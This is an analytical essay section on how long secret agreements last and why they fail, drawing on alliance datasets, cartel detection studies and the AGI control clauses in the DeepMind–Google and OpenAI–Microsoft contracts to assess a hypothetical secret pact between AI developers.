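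A tie here is a pair of allied states, so large alliances count for much more than small ones. An alliance with $n$ members contains $n(n-1)/2$ ties, so a two-member alliance has 1 and NATO, with its 12 founders, had 66. Suppose the world had one public alliance with 12 members and ten secret ones with two members each. Ten of the 11 alliances would be secret (91%), but only 10 of the 76 ties (13%). Alliances typically had a dozen or more members in the early nineteenth century and after 1945, but only about three in the decades between, so some of the contrast between those periods comes from counting ties rather than alliances. The counting method does not explain the decline after the First World War, because alliances were still small in the 1920s and 1930s.

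ATOP also counts only written agreements signed by official representatives of independent states. Kennedy's promise to Khrushchev was oral and their countries were not allies, and nobody has found a written version of what Nixon and Meir agreed. The Japanese understandings were additions to a public treaty. Governments evidently still made secret promises after 1945, but in forms that a dataset of alliances can easily miss. Donaldson (2017), using foreign ministry archives, similarly disputes that diplomacy has become steadily more open. Of the evidence on how common secret agreements are today, the near-zero figure for formal alliances is therefore the least relevant to an unwritten understanding between a government and an AI company.

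### Why states hid them

Kuo argues that secrecy before 1917 spread from one agreement to the next. If a state has a secret alliance with one partner and then signs a public one with another, the secret partner will suspect that it now comes second, so it presses the state to keep later agreements secret too. The pressure grows with each secret partner. According to 1914-1918-online, the Austro-German alliance of 1879, one of the central agreements of the period, stayed secret until the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, chose to publish it in the late 1880s. Kuo notes that Austria-Hungary refused to let its partners go beyond the terms of that alliance in any later pact. An AI company with a private understanding with one investor or government might face similar objections if it wanted to announce a deal with another.

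Bils and Smith (2025), in *The logic of secret alliances*, argue that a state may hide an alliance, even one meant to deter its enemies, because a public alliance reveals whose side the state is on. A country that had regarded the state as friendly may discover that it is an adversary and act accordingly. In their model, states choose secrecy when there is enough uncertainty about who is aligned with whom. The possibility of secret alliances also weakens the deterrent effect of public ones.

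They argue that secret alliances almost disappeared in the Cold War because most states had clearly taken sides and because nuclear weapons made public alliances a stronger deterrent. Both changes came after 1945, so neither can explain why secrecy had already declined after the First World War. The reaction against the secret treaties that the Bolsheviks published is a more likely cause of that earlier decline. But the argument that states keep alliances secret when loyalties are uncertain fits AI companies fairly well. They compete with one another while sharing investors and renting computing power from their rivals' owners, and a company that openly joined forces with one competitor might lose a supplier.

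Bas and Schub (2016) tested their argument about hidden strength on secret alliances, because historians can identify these afterwards but usually can't measure other kinds of hidden strength. Conflict was more likely where states had such alliances. However, states that expect a war have more reason to seek secret allies, which may explain some of the association.

Kuo's data also include clauses that resemble pre-agreements, because they set out in advance how allies will divide what they hope to win. These clauses were common from 1873 to 1894 and from 1919 to 1938, when loose alliances with few shared institutions were also common. Alliances regularly collapsed in those periods, whereas only 3.89% collapsed at other times. Secrecy was common in the earlier period but not in the later one, so it can't be the main reason for the collapses. States in both periods expected their allies to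 change sides and did not build the joint bodies that might have held the alliances together. Two developers that signed a private letter without inspectors, an arbiter or any shared staff would be forming the same kind of loose alliance.

### Secrets that never came out

These cases and data include only secrets that someone eventually revealed. The six agreements cannot provide a success rate, because the most successful secret agreements may still be unknown. Historians also pay more attention to agreements that ended in war or scandal than to ones that governments quietly carried out.

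The timing of the revelations gives a rough idea of how long such a secret can last. The three oldest came out within seven years because a signatory's government collapsed, in Russia in 1917 and in Germany in 1945. Where both governments survived, disclosure took much longer. Former American officials confirmed the promise about Turkey after 20 years, Reischauer discussed the port visits after 21, and Wakaizumi published his account of the Okinawa minute after 25.

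If half of all such secrets come out within 20 years, and the chance of exposure is the same every year, that chance is about 3.4% a year. An agreement made three years ago would then have had only a 10% chance of coming to light. Someone who initially thought a secret agreement on AI was 10% likely would still think it about 9% likely after three years without a disclosure. The true rate for governments could be even lower, since this estimate leaves out secrets that have never emerged. The rate for AI companies is probably higher, because their staff often move to competitors and courts can order them to hand over their emails.

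## Cartel studies: how secret agreements between companies end

Members of a cartel, like the two developers in the imaginary letter, make secret promises to their rivals that no court will enforce. Cartels have left more records than secret pacts between states, so economists can measure how long cartels lasted and identify what ended them.

### Secret cheating and price wars

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels are fundamentally unstable because a member can take customers from the others by secretly undercutting the agreed price. Every member is tempted to do this, so sooner or later they cheat and competition returns. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels, explains how later economists qualified this argument.

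Suppose a cartel earns 100 a year and splits it equally between two members. A member that undercuts the price slightly could take nearly the whole 100 for one year, but would earn nothing once competition returns. It gains by cheating only if it values next year's income at less than half of this year's. With ten members, each earns only 10 a year by staying loyal, so a member gains by cheating if it values next year's income at less than 90% of this year's.

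This assumes that the other members notice when one cheats. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose members see prices fall but can't tell whether a rival cheated or customers simply bought less. The members respond to any large fall with a temporary price war. The threat deters everyone from cheating, so price wars break out only when demand drops unexpectedly. The members still have to fight them, because cheating would be profitable if they let large price falls pass. To an outsider the cartel seems to have collapsed, even though the price war is how its members enforce the agreement.

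AI developers would have a similar problem. If one of them promised to slow down and then released a surprisingly strong model, its rival could not easily tell whether the developer had broken its promise or made a lucky breakthrough.

### How cartels keep their members honest

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. About 80% exchanged data on sales, production or prices, and about 80% gave each member its own territory or customers, which made cheating easier to spot. Hoffmann-La Roche could monitor its vitamin B2 agreement by reading Japanese export statistics, because only one other member, Takeda, produced the vitamin in Japan. European cartonboard makers sent regular reports to Fides, a company in Zurich, which added up the figures and sent back the totals.

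A third of the cartels had a rule for compensating members that sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that ended the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. Only 19% of the cartels punished a member for cheating.

Levenstein and Suslow then estimated how these practices affected the risk that a cartel would break up on its own, including when a member confessed. Cartels with compensation rules had an 86% lower risk in any given year, while cartels that punished members had about four times the risk of those that did not. Punishment may be a symptom rather than a cause, since it often reflected a deeper dispute over how to divide the market. But the result suggests that most successful cartels do not rely on the price wars Green and Porter described. Their members preferred to invest in finding out who was cheating.

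### What ended them

The 81 cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation prompted by a whistleblower or other source | 29 | 8.2 |
| Confession by a member seeking amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Investigation that grew out of another cartel case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Growing competition from outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
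| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Enforcement ended 66 of the 81, but this figure overstates the importance of enforcement because the sample includes only convicted cartels. The 2006 survey also covers cartels that were legal at the time. Its case studies include 50 cartels in 19 industries. Entry by outsiders ended just over a third of them, and disputes over terms and shares ended about a quarter. War ended 15%, legal action a little over 10%, and cheating less than 10%. In three older collections of international cartels, internal conflict accounts for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but this category combines cheating and disagreements.

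Average cartel duration in the survey's larger samples ranges from 3.7 to 10 years, but many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades.

Outsiders can destroy a cartel quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had decided to give up. The danger from outsiders grows with time because high prices attract new producers, whereas disputes over shares sometimes become easier to settle as members gain experience.

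### Leniency for the first to confess

In 1993 the US Department of Justice began offering automatic amnesty from fines and prison to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. The European Commission introduced its own program in 1996. Leniency gives each member a reason to confess as soon as it suspects another is about to.

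If a leniency program works, discoveries should rise at first, as existing cartels confess, and later fall below their old level because fewer new ones form. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) tested for this pattern in American cases, and the results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Levenstein and Suslow found that the yearly risk of breakup was about four times as high after 1995 as before, both for cartels that authorities uncovered without a member's help and for those that ended in other ways. Governments had also put more resources into pursuing international cartels by then, so the increase can't be attributed to leniency alone.

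A cartel is most likely to come to light once it is no longer profitable, because companies choose carefully what to confess. When the French company Rhône-Poulenc faced prosecution over a vitamin cartel, it told the authorities about a second cartel, in the feed additive methionine. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

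### The chance of discovery each year

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that a price-fixing conspiracy had at most a 13% to 17% chance of being indicted by the US government in any given year. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019) describe the method in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*. In Bryant and Eckard's model, cartels form at random and each faces the same constant risk, $\lambda$, of ending. Average duration is then $1/\lambda$, so a rate of 15% a year corresponds to an average life of 6.7 years, with many short-lived cartels and a few very long-lived ones. They fitted this model to the lifetimes of 184 cartels convicted between 1961 and 1988.

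If the chance of discovery is 15% a year, the chance that an agreement comes to light within $t$ years is

$$1-0.85^t,$$

which is 39% after three years, 56% after five and 80% after ten.

Later studies have produced similar numbers. García-Verdugo and colleagues estimate 10.7% for Spain and report an estimate of about 13% for the European Union. They also describe a study by Peter Ormosi that uses a method ecologists use to count animals. The study treats convicted companies like animals that researchers have marked and released, and estimates the chance of catching a company from those that authorities catch again. Its estimates for the European Union were mostly between 10% and 20%.

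### The cartels nobody caught

All these estimates rely on cartels that authorities caught. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that the lifetimes of these cartels can be used to estimate how often cartels end, but not how often authorities discover them. Bryant and Eckard's model treats every ending as a discovery, but a cartel can also dissolve without being discovered. If 15% of cartels end each year, those in the court records will have the same mix of ages whether authorities catch nearly all of them or only a few, so the detection rate is at most 15% a year.

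The table below shows how much this matters. The figures in the middle columns apply if the agreement stays in force, and those in the last column apply if 15% of cartels end each year for either reason.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Share of cartels ever discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% | all |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | one in 3 |
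| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | one in 15 |

The data on lifetimes fit all three rows equally well. Many researchers have nevertheless used 15% as the chance of getting caught, and Harrington admits that he did too. Economists cited these studies to an American appeals court to support the claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, but Harrington and Wei found no basis for inferring what share goes undetected.

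Court records could also mislead about how long cartels last. Unstable cartels often fall apart before anyone notices them, which makes the typical cartel look longer-lived than it is. Cartels that are easy to detect are overrepresented and tend to be short-lived, which has the opposite effect. Harrington and Wei estimate that the two effects largely cancel out. The discovered American cartels they studied lasted 5.8 years on average, and they put the true average for all cartels between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. But their model assumes that no sizable group of cartels runs almost no risk of either collapse or discovery, and an agreement in a letter known only to two chief executives might run that little risk.

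In the earlier example, three years of silence would lower the probability of a secret agreement on AI from 10% to about 6% if the detection rate were 15%, but only to about 9% if it were 5%.

### Would a pact between AI developers last?

The 81 convicted cartels had between 2 and 35 members, and the number of members made no significant difference to how long they lasted. This gives little support to the theory that a small group finds it easier to agree and to notice cheating. The theory is relevant to AI because only a few companies can build the most advanced systems.

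Regular contact seems to matter more. Members of all 81 cartels met face to face, and the cartels that used a trade association were much less likely to break up on their own. They were also about two and a half times as likely to be uncovered by the authorities, probably because associations keep records. An industry body would give AI developers the same opportunity to build trust, but it would also create similar records.

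Rapid technical change would make a pact harder to sustain. Cartels divide the market according to what each member can produce now, and a member that expects to do better will want new terms. One maker of laminated tubes applied for amnesty because the cartel was keeping it out of the American market. New technology also helped end cartels in rubber, zinc, sulfur and nitrate. AI developers can overtake one another within months, so they would have to renegotiate often or accept terms that one of them resented.

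Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could have the same effect as the Chinese vitamin producers. If a third party published a comparable system soon after the winner built AGI, the letter's veto would lose most of its value. The winner would then have less to gain by breaking its promise, and the loser would have less reason to care if it did.

The chance that staff will expose a pact depends on what it requires them to do. Whistleblowers set off the investigations into cartels in lysine, citric acid, ferrosilicon and chemical tankers. AI researchers who change employers could also take what they know to a rival. But a cartel needs sales managers to run it every week, and its customers may notice the prices. The letter requires nothing of anyone until AGI arrives, so 15% a year is probably much too high an estimate of its chance of exposure. An agreement to pool chips or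 delay a training run would involve many engineers, so the cartel figures are a better guide to its chances of staying secret.

The size of the final prize is a more serious difference. American makers of electrical equipment rigged bids in the 1950s. For switchgear, which customers ordered often and in small amounts, they took turns winning according to a formula based on the phases of the moon. They couldn't do this for turbine generators, because a single order could be worth a year's sales, so they had to keep talking to each other. AGI would be a far larger prize than any generator, and the loser might not get another turn.

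Cartel members also rely on being able to punish members that cheat. Before one of the world wars, the American company Dow Chemical agreed to leave certain export markets for bromine products to German producers. It kept its promise until the war stopped the Germans from exporting. They could then no longer punish Dow, and it began selling in those markets. A developer that had lost the race to AGI might likewise be unable to punish the winner for breaking an agreement.

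Leniency could make the letter even less stable. It would apply only if the letter broke competition law, which is uncertain, although AI developers faced an antitrust suit in 2026. If it did apply, a developer that pulled ahead and regretted its promise could report the letter, receive amnesty and let the authorities cancel the agreement. It might then lose almost nothing by breaking the promise. A trailing developer that wanted to expose its rival could also receive amnesty, but it would lose its claim to a share of control.

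## Company records: contracts over AGI at DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's contract with its owner, Google, and OpenAI's contract with its largest investor, Microsoft, both dealt with control of AGI itself, so they are closer precedents for a pact on AI than cartels or wartime alliances. Google and Microsoft each paid for the research and agreed to give up power over the result if the laboratory built AGI. The parties kept important terms private. Both promises had lost most of their force before either laboratory declared that it had built AGI.

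### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind needed Google's money and computing power, but its founders did not want Google alone to control AGI. Google publicly promised to set up an ethics board, although The Verge notes that the board's membership and exact role were never clear.

In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the year before the sale. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarizes the report. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The public had therefore known about the planned board for about five years without knowing its most important power.

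This account relies on a person familiar with the deal, who believed that the contract gave the board solid legal backing. Neither company has published the text. It is unclear how the contract defined AGI or who would decide that AGI existed.

Sebastian Mallaby tells the next part of the story in *The Infinity Machine*, his book about DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The magazine *Colossus* published an excerpt. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so his account may favour DeepMind.

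The ethics board met in August 2015, and the meeting was a failure. Elon Musk, a board member, hosted it at his rocket company, SpaceX. He had a conflict of interest, because he was supposed to help oversee DeepMind's AGI but was already discussing a competitor. Court exhibits catalogued by The Verge (2026) include a June 2015 email exchange in which Sam Altman set out a plan for a new AI lab, and Musk and Altman launched OpenAI that December. Such boards generally have this problem, because many of the people who understand the technology well enough to oversee it also have a stake in who wins.

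### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders then sought a stronger arrangement, in a plan known as Project Mario. The plan would give the company a new board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independent members.

If the board decided by simple majority and each company's members voted together, either side would have needed two of the three independent members to win a disputed vote. If each independent was equally likely to support either side, each company would have won half of these votes. But if Alphabet could count on one independent, it would have needed only one of the other two and would have won 75% of the time, so the board's independence would have depended heavily on who chose those three people.

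By 2016 the plan was in a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of proposed terms. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected to it. Google was making AI central to its products, and it would have lost control of something it increasingly needed if DeepMind became independent. DeepMind's leaders looked for outside money as leverage. They could not take the company elsewhere because Google owned it, but with enough money they could more credibly threaten to leave and start a new one.

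A second term sheet, in 2018, included $15 billion in funding over ten years, but this deal also collapsed. DeepMind could hardly have paid for its research alone, so independence would have meant little without the funding. But the funding would also have kept DeepMind reliant on its parent for a decade, and the parent could have delayed a payment if it disliked one of the new board's decisions.

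Google ended the talks in April 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month in *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. According to The Verge, a review council staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. It is unclear what happened to the original ethics board. If the contract is still in force, it may give control of AGI to a board with no members.

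Hassabis has defended staying at Google by saying it gives him a seat at the table, but that kind of influence can be easier to lose than a contractual right. On August 5, 2026, he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory and reports directly to Pichai. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) describes employees who saw the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Hassabis may still have influence as chairman, but it now depends more on whether Pichai and Kavukcuoglu listen to him.

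### The OpenAI founders' dispute in 2017

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, partly because its founders did not want Google to control AGI. Within two years, the founders were arguing about which of them would control it. By 2017 they were discussing a for-profit company that could raise much more money, and Musk wanted to be in charge of it.

Emails released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show that in August 2017 Shivon Zilis, who was advising OpenAI, told him that his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever could accept his control for the first two or three years. But they insisted on an ironclad agreement in advance that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it.

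Musk said that his initial control would soon be diluted. In September, Sutskever replied by email for himself and Brockman that the proposed structure still gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They feared that he would decide to keep that control as the company made progress, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because once the company was on course to build AGI, it would matter more than they did.

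This is how two people saw the commitment problem while deciding whether to sign. Musk responded the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit. He left in 2018.

When the case came to trial in 2026, Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman also recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children." Altman was defending himself against a claim that could have cost him his job, so he had reason to make Musk sound alarming. But the 2017 emails show that the co-founders were worried about Musk's control years before the lawsuit.

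### What the trial added

Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity. He had given it $38 million but acknowledged in court that no contract set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He told the jury, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," and said he had relied on his understanding of OpenAI's mission and on its corporate charter.

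On May 18 the advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken it. According to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, the jury found that Musk had known about the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021. A party to an informal promise about AGI might similarly watch the other side gradually depart from it for years, and find that the deadline to sue had passed by the time the stakes were obvious.

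The trial was more useful as a source of documents. The two sides submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes. The exhibits also included Brockman's diaries and the 2019 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

### OpenAI's public promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its Charter, a public statement of principles from April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical condition for this, according to the Charter, would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

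Like the imaginary letter, this promise sets out what one developer will do if another is about to win. But it is public, OpenAI asked for nothing in return, and no rival is a party that could enforce it. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to winning, and it could avoid its obligation by deciding that the rival fell short on either point. OpenAI has not publicly applied the promise to any rival.

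The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so keeping the promise would require rival developers to negotiate how they would work together on AGI, perhaps only months before it arrived. Nothing in the Charter requires them to publish the result, so a company could follow a public commitment to safety and end up with an undisclosed agreement on control.

### Microsoft's promise to let go of AGI

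In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. OpenAI announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies." Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's later explanation that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover AGI.

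The public therefore knew that this clause existed but had not seen the contract. The contract ran to 36 pages and defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording is almost the same as in the Charter, where it describes a goal, but it is vague for a term that triggers a contract clause.

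Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, The Information reports, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The promise seemed to carry little risk. Suppose Microsoft would lose 100 if the clause took effect and gave that a 1% chance. Its expected loss would be 1. If it later raised its estimate to 30%, its expected loss would be 30, and it would be willing to give up a lot to have the clause changed. Developers may find a pre-agreement easiest to sign when they doubt that it will ever matter, but it will come under pressure as soon as they take AGI seriously.

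OpenAI's board could take AGI away from Microsoft, but Microsoft had a more immediate power, a veto over major decisions at OpenAI, including changes to its structure. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 of the court documents, found that these decisions needed the approval of a majority of OpenAI's outside investors, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%.

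Microsoft also worried about its relationship with OpenAI. In April 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had given Microsoft its start in personal computers and then lost the lead to it. Nadella testified, according to GeekWire, that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted to be sure of access to whatever the partnership produced. A clause that would end this access when it was most valuable was hard to reconcile with that aim.

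### Who controlled the board that would decide

The clause relied on OpenAI's board being able to act against Microsoft's interests. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, the chief executive, without consulting Microsoft. By the next day Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ him and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that absorbing the whole team would have cost Microsoft about $25 billion. Much of the staff seemed ready to leave, and the board agreed within days to take Altman back.

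During talks over the new board, Altman asked Nadella and other Microsoft executives about possible members. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He said in court that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, while Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, joined later. Nadella added that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and formally it could have, because Microsoft had no seat or vote. But the directors who would decide whether OpenAI had built AGI now knew what might happen if they made a decision that both the staff and the main investor opposed.

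### The $100 billion test

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft redefined AGI in a further agreement that they did not disclose. The Information uncovered it in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, or about $100 billion.

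This test had little to do with whether AI could match people. A system could outperform most workers and still fail because competition had driven prices down, while a less capable system with no competitors might pass. The test protected Microsoft, whose rights would last until OpenAI had something that could pay investors in full. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, and Microsoft's access to new technology was due to end in 2030 in any case. If the test required actual profits, the clause was unlikely to take effect before that access ended.

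The phrase "ability to generate" may have given OpenAI more room, because its board could perhaps have cited a forecast instead of money already earned. The threshold for AGI might also have risen over time, if it was tied to the limits on returns. A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, and a footnote described an increase of 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double the return in four years.

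Outsiders who read OpenAI's public statements in 2023 and 2024 would have thought that its nonprofit board could withhold AGI from Microsoft by deciding that it had been achieved. They did not know about the financial condition. Of the terms known so far, this condition most resembles a secret side clause, because the published promise stayed in place while an unpublished definition made it much weaker.

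### Removing the trigger

OpenAI executives came to see the clause as leverage, since threatening to declare AGI could make Microsoft negotiate a better contract. But in 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft therefore had more leverage than OpenAI, because it could block the change by not approving it.

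OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on October 28, 2025, and both published the same list (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that the companies had not named any panel members, defined AGI or published criteria, and that leaders of both had recently dismissed the term in public.

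| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board (from 2023, with the profit test) | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Payments no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Did not cover AGI | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to secret research methods | Did not cover AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned in the announcement |
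| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Did not cover AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |

The most important change, in the second row, was that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models, including the model weights, even if the models were AGI. The clause was originally meant to deny Microsoft rights to AGI.

The new terms still made a significant exception for models that OpenAI used only internally or only for research. These counted as part of OpenAI's research methods, and Microsoft's rights to them would end once the panel verified AGI. The published summary therefore suggests that the terms would have rewarded OpenAI for not releasing AGI, by letting it keep the system from Microsoft.

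OpenAI also had a financial reason to declare AGI, because a successful declaration would have ended its revenue-share payments to Microsoft. These were about 20% of its revenue, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI's revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, so ending the payments would have saved it at least $4 billion a year at that level, and more as it grew. The panel would have had no agreed way of settling a dispute over the declaration.

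On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people after OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). On April 27, they changed the contract again. Microsoft (2026) wrote that OpenAI's payments would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," and OpenAI posted identical terms.

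Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is probably right about the money, and Microsoft's license to models and products now has a fixed end date. Neither company explained what happened to the rule on research methods, so reaching AGI might still have some undisclosed effect.

OpenAI must pay a total of $38 billion, according to reporting by The Information that GeekWire cites. At 20% of revenue, it would reach this limit after earning $190 billion. The companies had replaced an argument about the nature of intelligence with a sum that an accountant can check. They did so just before the summer of 2026, when, by Amodei's account, AI progress became drastically faster. If they had waited a year, they might have had to negotiate when the trigger was close.

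### Why the laboratories gave way

Bargaining theory predicts that the winner will break its promise after the transition, when nobody can punish it. At DeepMind and OpenAI, the promises weakened earlier because Google and Microsoft, which had promised to give up control of AGI, also supplied the money and computing power needed to build it. Their leverage was greatest before AGI, while the laboratories still needed them. Similarly, in the 1940s, a legal right to a say over the bomb gave Britain less leverage than a supply of uranium did.

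DeepMind did worse than OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind, whose search for outside money produced no lasting deal, and could end the talks and carry on as before. OpenAI had other investors, rapidly growing revenue and, by the end of 2025, other suppliers. A week after agreeing to the October terms, it signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon. In return for its concessions, OpenAI got, among other things, approval for its new structure, freedom to use other clouds and a limit on what it owed.

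The bodies that were supposed to keep the funders from controlling AGI did worse. DeepMind's ethics board has no known role today. OpenAI's nonprofit, which once controlled the company, became a minority shareholder in October 2025. The expert panel lost its role in deciding OpenAI's payments after six months, and there is no public sign that it ever considered a case. Each arrangement would have given someone other than the two companies' managers a say over AGI, but the managers could negotiate that role away or leave it empty.

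### The commercial explanation

All of this may be ordinary business. Companies revise long contracts when circumstances change, and OpenAI in 2026 was very different from the small laboratory that signed the 2019 agreement. Microsoft presented the last amendment as simplifying the partnership and giving both sides flexibility and certainty. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google's cloud business, so exclusive rights were becoming awkward. The Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) describes the amendment as another step in loosening the alliance.

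The AGI clause was also badly designed. Contracts often make a payment depend on a future event, but The Daily Star explains that the event is usually one nobody can dispute, such as regulators approving a drug by a certain date. A company that hoped to sell shares to the public had good reason to replace a trigger as vague as AGI, whether or not it also wanted to weaken a promise about control. Google also did nothing unusual in keeping tight control of a company it had bought.

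This explanation fits the OpenAI case well. Microsoft gave up its exclusive license and its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which it would not have needed to do if it had only been trying to get out of its promise. The revisions look like trades in which the AGI clause was one item among many. The explanation fits the DeepMind case less well, because Google is not known to have conceded anything when it ended the talks.

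But the commercial explanation does not make these promises look any safer. The clause was meant to put AGI beyond ordinary commercial terms, yet the companies treated it like any other part of the deal. Each change could be reasonable for both signatories and still leave the public, whom the clause was supposed to protect, with less protection than they had been told to expect. Two rival developers could revise a secret agreement in the same way, in good faith and by mutual consent, until little remained of the part that had justified it.

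### How the private terms came out

These contracts also provide some evidence about how long AI companies can keep such terms secret.

| What was private | When the parties agreed it | When it came out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board would control AGI | 2013 or 2014 | 2019 | A person familiar with the deal spoke to a magazine |
| Full text of the Microsoft–OpenAI contract | 2019 | 2026 | Trial exhibit |
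| Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI, of up to $2 billion | March 2021 | January 2023 | Microsoft revealed it with its next investment |
| The profit test for AGI | 2023 | December 2024 | Documents for investors reached reporters |

Two of the four secrets came out within two years, one after about five and one after nearly seven. Secret agreements between stable governments typically took 20 years or more to come out. This supports the idea that companies find secrets harder to keep than states do, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they include only secrets that came out.

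How the contracts became public matters more than the average. Investors had to know the profit test because it affected their returns. The 2019 contract became public because a former co-founder sued, and might otherwise have stayed private indefinitely. A letter between two chief executives would involve no new investment, and possibly no outsider would know enough to sue over it. Securities law could require some companies to disclose important contracts, but only if their lawyers judged that they met the legal test.

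### Why a pact between rivals would be different

DeepMind and OpenAI accepted terms about AGI because they needed money and computing power, and their funders accepted them because they wanted the technology. Rival developers have no such exchange to make with each other. To sign a similar agreement, they would need some other motive, such as insurance against losing or fear of a dangerous race. The contracts with funders are no evidence that such a motive has been strong enough to produce an agreement between rivals.

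The contracts are also not evidence of whether the winner of a race would keep its word, because nobody built AGI while either promise was in force. The arrangements failed at an earlier stage, when the parties could still renegotiate or walk away from talks. A laboratory and its funder also deal with each other constantly, so they have many chances to reopen their agreement and many things to trade. Two rivals, by contrast, might sign a letter, put it in a safe and not discuss it for years. Their promise could last longer because nobody had a reason to look at it, and then fail when it was first tested.

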